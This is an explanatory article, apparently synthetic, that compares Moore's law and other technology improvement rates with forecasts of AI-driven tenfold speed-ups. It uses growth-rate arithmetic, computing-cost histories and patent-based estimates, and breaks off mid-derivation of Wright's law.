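# Comparing Moore's law with AI-accelerated technological progress: growth-rate data, growth models and evidence

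## What is being compared, and on what scale

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted a doubling every year in a 1965 magazine article and revised this to every two years in 1975. The law is an observed trend rather than a law of nature, and Intel writes in *Moore's Law* that it became a target for the company and its competitors. They have pursued that target for almost sixty years, and the transistor count has become the standard example of fast, steady technological progress.

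Some researchers and AI developers now expect artificial intelligence to make technological progress at least ten times faster. Moore's law is an obvious historical trend to test this forecast against, but "ten times faster" is ambiguous. It could describe how quickly we fit more transistors onto silicon, invent things in general, or raise people's incomes. These have moved at very different speeds, and a tenfold speedup would mean something different for each, so we need to define the units before comparing the data.

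### Levels, growth rates and rising growth rates

A level is how much of something there is at a given date, such as transistors on a chip or dollars of income per person. A growth rate is how fast that level rises relative to its current size. The simplest measure is the continuous growth rate, $g$. A quantity growing at this rate multiplies by $e^{gt}$ over $t$ years and doubles in $0.693/g$ years, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

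With a doubling time of two years, Moore's law implies a continuous growth rate of 34.7% a year. This is equivalent to a 41.4% increase in the transistor count from one year to the next, because growth compounds within the year. Over a decade, the count doubles five times, increasing by a factor of 32.

An economy that grows 30% a year, compounded annually, has a continuous growth rate of 26.2% a year and doubles every 2.6 years. A technology that improves tenfold in a decade has a continuous growth rate of 23% a year (25.9% compounded annually) and doubles about every three years.

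The two conventions diverge as growth gets faster, and forecasts about AI involve very fast growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the fullest arguments for a large speed-up, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that on current trends the research work that AI systems can do would grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows 4% a year. They call the AI figure 600 times faster, which comes from dividing a 2,400% annual rise by a 4% one. With continuous rates, the same comparison is 322% against 3.9%, a ratio of about 82. That is still enormous, and their argument doesn't depend on the difference. But the choice of convention alone changes the ratio sevenfold, which is larger than some of the effects in dispute.

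On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, a constant growth rate makes a straight line and a *rising* growth rate makes a line that bends upward. Moore's law is a straight line. People sometimes describe it as accelerating because each doubling adds more transistors than the one before, but the growth rate is constant (and Moore's 1975 revision halved his predicted rate). Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives world output as an example of a growth rate that did rise. That rate took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to climb from 0.3% to 3%. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year for the past 150 years. Whether growth looks constant or rising depends a good deal on the chart's starting date.

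The speed-up factor, which is a measure's new growth rate divided by its old one, gives "faster" an exact meaning. If a technology used to improve at a continuous rate of 5% a year and now improves at 10%, the factor is 2, regardless of how good the technology was to begin with. A century of progress in a decade corresponds to a factor of 10.

### Measuring technology when there is nothing to count

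Anyone with the data can count transistors. "Technology" as a whole has no such unit, so economists work it out from what is left over. They take the growth of output, subtract the part that growth in labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) accounts for, and name the remainder total factor productivity, or TFP. In the version that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, takes from the economist Robert Solow's work of 1957, the sum is

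$$g_{TFP} = g_{output} - \omega_K\, g_{capital} - \omega_L\, g_{labour}$$

where the weights $\omega_K$ and $\omega_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and to labour. Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 4% and labour 1%, and capital earns 35% of income. Capital then accounts for 1.4 points of the growth and labour for 0.65, which leaves TFP growth of 0.95% a year.

Solow interpreted this remainder as technical change. But it also includes the effects of everything else that statisticians did not measure as an input. The Bureau lists economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources to better uses among the remainder's sources. TFP is therefore a rough measure of technology, though still the best one for the economy as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use it to measure progress, and in their model ordinary progress means TFP growth of 1.25% a year.

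### Three claims that are easy to run together

The narrowest claim concerns AI software. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "software feedback loop", in which each generation of AI systems improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next, without needing more chips. They think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would drive accelerating progress. The natural measure of this progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability.

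MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a broader claim, that AI able to stand in for human researchers would more likely than not bring "a century in a decade" across science and engineering taken together. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a version of this claim for biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise "10x or more", and that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine could fit into 5 to 10. These ranges imply a speed-up of between 5 times (50 years of progress in 10) and 20 times (100 years in 5).

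Many AI researchers take the idea of AI-accelerated technological progress seriously without being convinced of it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked people who publish in the field to suppose that machines can outdo human workers at every task. Respondents then judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly right in the 41–60% band. On a separate question, the median chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of such machines and 80% within thirty. These medians have not moved since 2016, although AI has changed greatly, so they probably reflect general attitudes more than new evidence.

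The third claim is about the whole economy. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the world's total output, and calls it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), from the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

A person can accept one of these claims and doubt the next, as the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones does. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he says AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that growth may well speed up. But he expects "weak links", the slow tasks that production cannot do without, to delay the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes his case that AI can keep improving very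 rapidly while adding only modestly to overall growth in the medium term.

People attach the phrase "ten times" to both the technology claim and the economy claim, but the two imply different growth rates. World output now grows at about 3% a year, so 30% growth is a speed-up factor of just under 9. Multiplying TFP growth of 1.25% by ten gives about 13% a year, less than half of 30%. The rest would have to come from more factories, more robots and more computers doing the work of employees. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat this "industrial explosion" as a separate step from the "technology explosion".

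### Four possible scales

Engineers usually report the doubling time of some performance measure, which other people can check. But a doubling time doesn't show how much a doubling is worth. Jones points out that a person at a desktop computer today commands 100 million times more transistors than people did in the 1970s, but is plainly not 100 million times more productive. His figure agrees with Moore's law, since 100 million is between 26 and 27 doublings, or about 53 years of growth at one doubling every two years. Over the same 53 years, an economy that grows 2% a year does not quite triple.

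Progress can also be measured in years at the old rate. "A century in a decade" uses this scale, as does a speed-up factor, which is the number of years of old-rate progress made in one new year. The units cancel, so chips, crops and incomes can all go on the same axis. The weakness of this scale is that it depends on the choice of baseline. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a normal century as one in which the number of researchers keeps growing at 4% a year, which would make the research workforce about fifty times larger by the end. That much growth isn't very likely. Davidson expects slower population growth to slow the growth in researchers, and therefore progress. Amodei's baseline is what human biologists *would have* achieved in the next 50 to 100 years. If their progress was going to slow down anyway, his target is easier to hit than one that assumes the last century's pace.

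A century of progress in a decade is an average over all of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that it could happen with no progress at all in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. Someone waiting for a cure might reasonably give medicine more weight in the average.

A third scale is research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Research productivity therefore fell about 20-fold, a decline that TFP growth alone doesn't show. This matters for AI because the whole case for a speed-up rests on AI supplying more research effort. But research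 productivity is a poor measure of how fast technology is advancing. If every running copy of a model counts as a researcher, it could collapse even as technological progress accelerates sharply.

The last measure is economic output, which has the longest record, covers everything that people buy and sell, and weights each technology by how much they spend on it. But output also changes for reasons unrelated to invention, such as population growth, and a new technology affects it only once firms use it. For government and non-profit bodies, statisticians estimate output mainly from staff pay, so a large technological improvement in treatment at a public hospital could leave measured output almost unchanged. Because this method builds in little or no productivity growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves these bodies out of its main productivity figures.

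None of these is enough on its own. The speed-up factor is the best common scale because it has no units and applies to any series, but it means little unless we know which measure it refers to, how many years it covers, and how much extra research effort it involved.

### Ten times faster, worked through

If the growth rate in Moore's law were ten times higher, the doubling time would fall from two years to 0.2 years, or 2.4 months. A decade would then contain fifty doublings instead of five, which is growth by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same tenfold speed-up when they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, transistor counts grow a million-fold in four years, which is twenty doublings.

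This could not happen to transistors on a chip for ten years running. A chip that starts with 100 billion transistors would finish with $10^{26}$, but a gram of silicon contains only about $2 \times 10^{22}$ atoms. A forecast of tenfold faster progress therefore can't sensibly mean that every existing trend becomes ten times steeper and stays that way. Some trends would hit physical limits within a few years, and further progress would have to come from somewhere else.

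An economy that grows 2% a year gains 21.9% in ten years. At ten times the speed, it would gain that much every year, and after ten years it would be 7.2 times its original size. An average income of $50,000 would become about $360,000. The United States has had a roughly sevenfold rise before, but over a century.

The table gives both cases, along with TFP at 1.25% a year.

| Measure | Old doubling time | Old gain in a decade | Doubling time at ten times the speed | Gain in a decade at ten times the speed |
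|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 2 years | 32-fold | 2.4 months | about $10^{15}$-fold |
| Economy growing 2% a year | 35 years | 1.22-fold | 3.5 years | 7.2-fold |
| TFP growing 1.25% a year | 56 years | 1.13-fold | 5.6 years | 3.5-fold |

Every row applies the same tenfold speed-up, which looks less dramatic for series that were growing slowly to begin with. It looks physically absurd for transistors but only unprecedented for TFP, where a "century in a decade" means a level three and a half times higher.

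### Where comparisons go wrong

The easiest mistake is to use evidence from the fastest-growing series, such as chips or software, to draw conclusions about the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a US economy in which machines gradually take over tasks, including research tasks. When the model is fitted to the history of the whole private business sector, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. When it is fitted to the computer sector, so that AI in effect makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. (The paper is a preliminary draft, and the infinite incomes are not a literal forecast.) The two runs use the same model and differ mainly in the historical data used to fit it.

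A subtler form of this mistake is to compare the growth rates of two different technologies and call the ratio a speed-up. A speed-up is a change in the same measure over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of algorithmic efficiency in AI training at about threefold a year, a doubling every seven and a half months. That is about three times the growth rate of Moore's law, but only because one technology is improving faster than another, as many always have.

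People also mistake a one-off gain for a lasting rise in growth. If a new tool raises an economy's output by 10% in one year, and the economy otherwise grows 2% a year, the speed-up factor is nearly 6 over that year, about 1.5 over the decade and 1.05 over the century. The economy stays 10% richer than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to 2%. A speed-up factor that shrinks like this as the window gets longer is a sign of a one-off gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most new technologies are at best "a one-off multiplier on researcher productivity" and can't keep progress accelerating on their own. A finding that AI lets people write code twice as fast is, so far, evidence only of a one-off gain. For a lasting rise in growth, AI's contribution would have to keep increasing year after year.

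The comparison also has to separate technical progress from spending. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' terms, getting more output from more inputs is a movement *along* the production function, while higher productivity shifts the function itself. Progress in AI mixes the two. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these make "effective" computing power grow more than tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 60% of that growth is raw computing power, though the figure gets quoted as if it were all technical progress. Part of the growth in raw computing power is also technical progress, since chips have become better and cheaper, but much of the rest comes from developers buying more chips. Such spending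 faces limits that ideas do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow by roughly another 10,000-fold before they run into shortages of electrical power and other obstacles, which would take a little over six years at 4.5-fold a year.

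## Measuring the speed of semiconductor progress

Gordon Moore's original claim was about cost. In April 1965, Moore ran the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor. His paper that month, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), examined how many components (transistors, resistors and diodes) a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But it also makes the chip more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point the cost of discarded chips exceeds the savings. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

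Moore drew his line through only five points, from the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His article also contained a second, slower trend. He forecast that the manufacturing cost per component would fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, which is a continuous rate of 46% a year, or a halving every 18 months.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that annual doubling had held. By then he was tracking the most complex chips rather than the cheapest per component, and their component count had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into each unit of area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from designs that left less of the surface to wiring and gaps between components. Moore thought better design could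 add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips were already close to the tightest possible layout. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the component count every 1.7 years. He forecast that the overall trend would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

The often-quoted 18-month figure comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was talking about chip speed, not the number of components.

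### Counting transistors

Two chips give a rough estimate of how fast transistor counts have grown. Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion. That is a 90-million-fold rise in 53 years. The count doubled 26.4 times, or once every 2.0 years, which is a continuous growth rate of 34.6% a year. Growth was similar before and after 2000. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* compares the 4004 with Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million transistors, and puts the growth at 34% a year. From the Pentium 4 to Blackwell, it is 35% a year.

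This measure shows no slowdown, but some of the growth came from using more silicon. The 4004 had an area of about 12 square millimetres, whereas Blackwell consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of roughly 800 square millimetres each, connected by a fast link so that they work as one processor. Each die is already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose from about 190 to about 130 million, or 19.4 doublings at one every 2.7 years. The other seven doublings came from extra area, six from larger dies and one from joining two of them. On a logarithmic scale, extra area accounts for 27% of the growth in the transistor count, the same share as in Moore's breakdown of the years to 1975.

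Chipmakers can keep transistor counts on trend by adding silicon, but the extra silicon costs money. Nvidia's Blackwell sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and its transistor count is little help in answering Moore's original question of how cheap a component can get.

The newest figures show transistor density growing much more slowly than its long-run average. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Blackwell, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. The nanometre figures are brand names and no longer measure any part of the transistor. TSMC advertises that the new process fits about 15% more transistors in the same area than the version of its 3-nanometre process that entered production two years earlier. That is a continuous rate of 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years, although one step between processes may not be representative.

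Cost per transistor may even be rising. TSMC keeps its prices confidential, but press reports have put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000 and a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000. If those figures are roughly right, customers pay 50% more for 15% more transistors, so each transistor costs about 30% more.

### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster. Moore had noticed in 1965 that a shrunken circuit could run at higher speed without using more power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the general rule. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is

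$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, so that each transistor takes up half the area. Capacitance and voltage can then both fall by a factor of 1.4, while clock speed rises by the same factor. The power per transistor halves, and since twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, the heat from that area stays the same. This is Dennard scaling, and while it lasted, each generation of chips brought more transistors and a faster clock with no extra heat.

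Dennard scaling broke down because the voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, transistors leak current because they do not switch off completely. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors no longer reduces the power each one uses, so the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock speed had grown 28% a year between the 1990s and the early 2000s among the machines compared in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007). It then stalled, while transistor counts kept rising.

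Engineers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only with work that can be divided among them. On the standard test programs that Coyle and Hampton use, the time to finish a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, but the number of tasks a chip could complete in a given time kept growing at its old pace until about 2015.

### Computation per dollar

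Most users care about how much computing they can buy, however the chip provides it. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured this for 253 devices from the nineteenth century to 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person calculating by hand, who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For early calculators, most of which could only add, he used the time an addition took. For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s, he relied largely on a formula that combines calculating speed with memory and other features, and for later ones he used scores on standard test programs. He then divided each machine's computing power by the cost of owning and running it, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

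Errors could easily build up in an index that links this many measures over a trillion-fold improvement, so Nordhaus checked it by comparing a computer directly with hand calculation. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell desktop. The direct comparison showed that the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, while the chained index gave 410 billion. The data from before 1945 are much less reliable, and Nordhaus warns that estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

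Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, nearly all of it after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Improvement before the war averaged around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the economy as a whole. His statistical test dates the change in trend to 1944. The cost per computation fell at continuously compounded rates of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980.

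Nordhaus puts the average improvement since 1945 at 45% a year, about 15 times the prewar rate of 3%, and the faster rate lasted for sixty years. So there is a precedent for a sustained, more than tenfold increase in a single technology's rate of improvement. The increase required a change from mechanical to electronic computing. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the direct effect on overall growth was small for decades.

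The measured rate of progress depends on the product as well as the period. The US government's inflation-adjusted price index for computers and peripherals fell 18% a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computing fell 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. Part of the gap arises because the price of a computer also covers the case, drives and assembly, which were getting cheaper much more slowly than processors. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor.

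Coyle and Hampton measure progress up to 2022 by matching test scores to the prices of individual chips. They cover ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which most AI systems run on. Their rates come from base-10 logarithms, whereas continuous growth rates use natural logarithms, so they need converting before they can be compared with Nordhaus's. For example, their "1.4%" a year for CPUs after 2015 is a continuous rate of 3.2%. The table includes this conversion and shows the main series on one scale.

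| Measure | Period | Continuous growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chips (Moore) | 1959–1975 | 69% | 1 year |
| Transistors per processor (4004 to Blackwell) | 1971–2024 | 35% | 2.0 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre (same chips) | 1971–2024 | 25% | 2.7 years |
| Computation per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| Computation per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1980–2006 | 64% | 1.1 years |
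| CPU computation per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| CPU computation per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | 2005–2015 | 21% | 3.4 years |
| CPU computation per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| GPU computation per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 33% | 2.1 years |
| GPU computation per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 19% | 3.7 years |

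The CPU rate probably fell less sharply after 2015 than the average indicates. One of the four tests behind the average, for single tasks in decimal arithmetic, shows the cost of computing rising, perhaps because AI and similar work had raised demand for chips that do such arithmetic well. Without that test the rate would be about 9% a year. The pandemic also disrupted supply from 2020, although the slowdown began earlier.

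The GPU figures also show a slowdown, even though GPUs are supposed to be the part of the industry that is still improving quickly. Their 19% a year is lower than Nordhaus's rate for any decade since the Second World War, the slowest of which was 22% a year in the decade from 1975. The comparison is loose because Nordhaus priced whole computers, not chips. The overall rate of progress in computing depends on the share done on GPUs, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton's combined index improves by about 4% a year after 2015 if the GPU share rose from 1% in 2006 to 5% by 2022, and by 19% a year if it rose to 50%.

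Their data end before the boom in AI chips. Epoch AI, the research institute whose GPU data they used, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of leading AI hardware was improving by about 30% a year, equivalent to 26% compounded continuously, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Figures for 2025 and 2026 are less certain because the largest buyers negotiate their prices in private. Headline comparisons between chip generations can also mislead if they use different number formats, since a chip performs more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers.

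### Whether computing has accelerated

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued that the growth rate of computing is itself rising, as part of his "law of accelerating returns". In a talk at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that computing took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second per thousand dollars, and that the industry was by then adding another million every day.

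Steady exponential growth would produce the same contrast. A quantity that doubles every year will be growing by one unit a day about nine years after it reaches one unit.

Growth rates are better evidence. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plotted 150 computers and found that computing power per dollar had risen a thousandfold every twenty years and later every ten. These are continuous growth rates of 35% and 69% a year, close to Nordhaus's 37% and 64%. The two disagree about the years before the Second World War, though. Moravec estimates that the speed of calculation rose a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, whereas Nordhaus estimates that mechanical calculators brought about a tenfold gain. As a result, Moravec's curve bends upward fairly smoothly for a century, while Nordhaus's is nearly flat and then turns sharply upward.

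Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration formally. They took six measures of progress: storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each with a matching measure per dollar. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-setting devices and fitted the curve

$$y(t) = \left(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

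where $y$ is performance and $\lambda$ sets the shape. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. When $\lambda$ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, $0.693 \times |\lambda|$, until it reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. That can't happen, so a trend of this kind has to break down at some point.

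In all six cases, $\lambda$ was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected constant exponential growth. They then compared their curve with Kurzweil's version, in which the growth rate rises exponentially, and with a model that joins two constant growth rates at a single break. They scored each model on fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The model with two constant rates scored better than their curve in five of the six cases, and Kurzweil's version scored worse than their curve in four. The differences were too small to rank the three models confidently.

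Progress in computing did speed up over the twentieth century, but these data don't show whether its growth rate rose steadily or jumped once, in the 1940s. A steady rise would be a reason to expect still faster growth, whereas a single jump would show only that a change of technology can raise the rate, and would give no reason to expect another jump at any particular time.

Later data don't favour steady acceleration. Nagy and colleagues used other researchers' data, published in 2006, which was too early to show most of the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry forecast to extend the trend in clock speed to 2016, and that actual speeds fell far short. Growth in computer memory capacity also slowed. The capacity of a new memory chip quadrupled every three years for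 two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The continuous growth rate fell from 46% a year to 35% and then to 17%.

### How much room is left

Forecasts of the end of Moore's law have a poor record, and Moore was careful about making them. In 1975 he expected no basic obstacle to finer lines at least until they were about one micrometre wide, and chipmakers have since gone far below that. We can still put rough bounds on how much progress remains.

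At Blackwell's density, each transistor and its share of the wiring occupy a square about 88 nanometres on a side, a length of some 370 silicon atoms. Fitting all of this into a square 10 nanometres on a side would be extremely difficult, because electrons leak through barriers only a few nanometres thick, and the contacts and wires need space as well. If engineers eventually managed it, density would rise 77-fold, or a little over six doublings. That would take about 17 years at the average pace since 1971, and less than two years at ten times that pace.

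Stacking transistors in layers would fit more of them on a chip, and flash memory manufacturers already do this. Processors are harder to stack because they run hot. Moore argued in 1965 that integrated circuits would not overheat because they are flat, with a cooling surface close to every source of heat. A stack loses much of that advantage, so each operation would have to use less energy as manufacturers add layers.

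In principle, energy efficiency could still improve a lot. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules for erasing one bit of information at room temperature. Blackwell uses roughly $4 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for one operation with 16-bit numbers. Even if each operation erases several thousand bits, that is at least ten thousand times the minimum. Conventional circuits would stay well above the minimum, since they also use energy to charge wires and need enough voltage to switch reliably. Going much further would probably take a different kind of device, as it did in the 1940s.

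The cost of building chip factories may limit progress before the size of atoms does. Nagy and colleagues quote a 2004 estimate by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, or grows continuously at 23% a year. Transistor output per factory must grow at the same rate to keep the construction cost per transistor from rising. Transistor density used to grow about that fast, so factories could meet this requirement without processing more wafers. Density growth of 7% a year would provide less than a third of the required increase. The number of researchers needed to sustain the trend has also been rising.

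## Measuring the speed of other technologies

Transistor counts have grown by about 35% a year for half a century. To judge whether that is typical, we need rates for many technologies, measured in the same way. Christopher Magee and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent years collecting them. Their paper *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) fitted exponential curves to data from 28 technological domains. A domain is a group of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs count as two domains even though both give light.

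*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) describes how to measure a technology's rate of improvement. For each domain, researchers choose a measure of performance that matters to buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They collect values over a long period and plot the natural logarithm of performance against time. The slope is the continuous growth rate.

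The 28 rates run from 3.1% to 65% a year. Triulzi and Magee (2020) published them in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, along with rates for two domains added later, magnetic materials and hybrid corn. The table shows a selection.

| Domain | Measure | Continuous growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | Bandwidth times distance, per dollar | 65% | 1.1 years |
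| Wireless telecommunication | Data rate | 50% | 1.4 years |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 43% | 1.6 years |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 36% | 1.9 years |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 29% | 2.4 years |
| Passenger aircraft | Passenger-miles per hour | 12% | 5.7 years |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 9.5% | 7.3 years |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7% | 10 years |
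| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1.2% | 58 years |

Processors rank seventh fastest of the 30 domains, and the median domain improves about 15% a year. Thirteen domains improve by at least 24% a year, and the other seventeen by less than 16%. Apart from LEDs and industrial 3D printing, the faster group consists of technologies that handle information, take medical images or help make chips.

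Some of the spread comes from the choice of measure. For 3D printing, the researchers multiplied printing speed by build volume and divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Growth rates add up when quantities are multiplied, so if each of these five features improved by 7.5% a year, the combined measure would improve by 37.5%. A measure based on one feature, like energy per kilogram, doesn't add up several improvements in this way. The measured rate for 3D printing is 37.6%, based on only five data points.

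### Estimating the rest from patents

Long performance records are rare, and hardly anyone has kept them for software or clinical medicine. Researchers have therefore looked for patent features that could predict how fast a technology is improving. Benson and Magee tested ten features on the 28 domains. The best predictor was how often other patents cited a domain's patents within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured rate of improvement.

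In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) extended this approach to almost the entire US patent system. They started with about five million patents granted between 1976 and 2015, which the patent office had sorted under both an American and an international classification. They treated the overlap between an American class and an international class as a domain if it was larger than chance would explain and held at least 100 patents. This gave them 1,757 domains, containing 97% of the patents.

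They then measured how central each patent was in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the paths that link earlier inventions to later ones. Each patent received a score between 0 and 1, and Singh and colleagues turned a domain's average score, $X$, into an improvement rate, $k$, with an equation fitted to the 30 measured domains:

$$k = c\,e^{6.22X - 4.97}$$

Here $c$ corrects for the use of logarithms in the fitting. Before that correction, an average score of 0.5 gives a rate of 15% a year, and each extra 0.1 multiplies the rate by 1.9.

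The mean of the estimated rates is 19% a year, but a few very fast domains pull it up. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. Singh and colleagues use a rate of 36.5% a year for computer chips. Only 201 domains (11%) improve faster, and more than half of them are in computing and communications. Hair removal devices, candles and hand tools are among the slowest, at 2% or 3% a year. The Moore's law rate is therefore about three times that of the typical technology, though far from the fastest.

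The estimates for software need more caution. The highest, for managing client-server networks, is 229% a year, which would mean nearly tenfold every year. No domain used to fit the equation improved faster than 65% a year, so the software figures extrapolate far beyond the data. An earlier version of the equation put electronic computation at 102% a year, against a measured rate of 33%. That version came within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. That accuracy is enough to rank technologies roughly, but not to tell how fast any one of them is improving.

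Chips also look exceptional in a different collection of cost data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles cost or price records for 66 technologies. Only five got cheaper by more than 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Another 48 got cheaper by 1% to 12% a year, and the remaining 13 showed no statistically significant improvement. The sample is lopsided, since many of the series are for industrial chemicals and come from a 1972 book, but it covers much more of ordinary industry than Magee's does.

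Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation for the differences. In their model, all domains draw on a common pool of technical ideas, which grows exponentially because existing ideas combine to make new ones. The improvement rate of domain $J$ is

$$k_J = \frac{A_J}{d_J}\,K$$

where $K$ is the growth rate of the pool. $A_J$ measures how strongly performance responds when engineers change a design dimension such as size, and $d_J$ is the number of other components that a change to one component affects. Chips benefit from a low $d_J$, because engineers can often improve one part without redesigning the rest. In an engine, the parts have to fit together mechanically and cope with each other's heat and weight. If this is right, AI that made the pool of ideas grow ten times as fast would speed up every domain tenfold and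 leave their ranking unchanged. The model agrees with known trends, but it has not had much independent testing.

### Improvement with time or with production

All these rates describe improvement as a function of time, which researchers call the generalized Moore's law. An older rule uses production instead. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell by a constant percentage each time the cumulative number built doubled. This is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve. If $c$ is the cost per unit and $Z$ is cumulative production, the two rules are

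$$c(t) = c_0\,e^{-kt} \quad \text{(Moore)} \qquad\qquad c = c_1\,Z^{-w} \quad \text{(Wright)}$$

Now suppose annual production has always grown at a continuous rate $r$, so that it equals $Q_0 e^{rt}$. Adding up all past production gives

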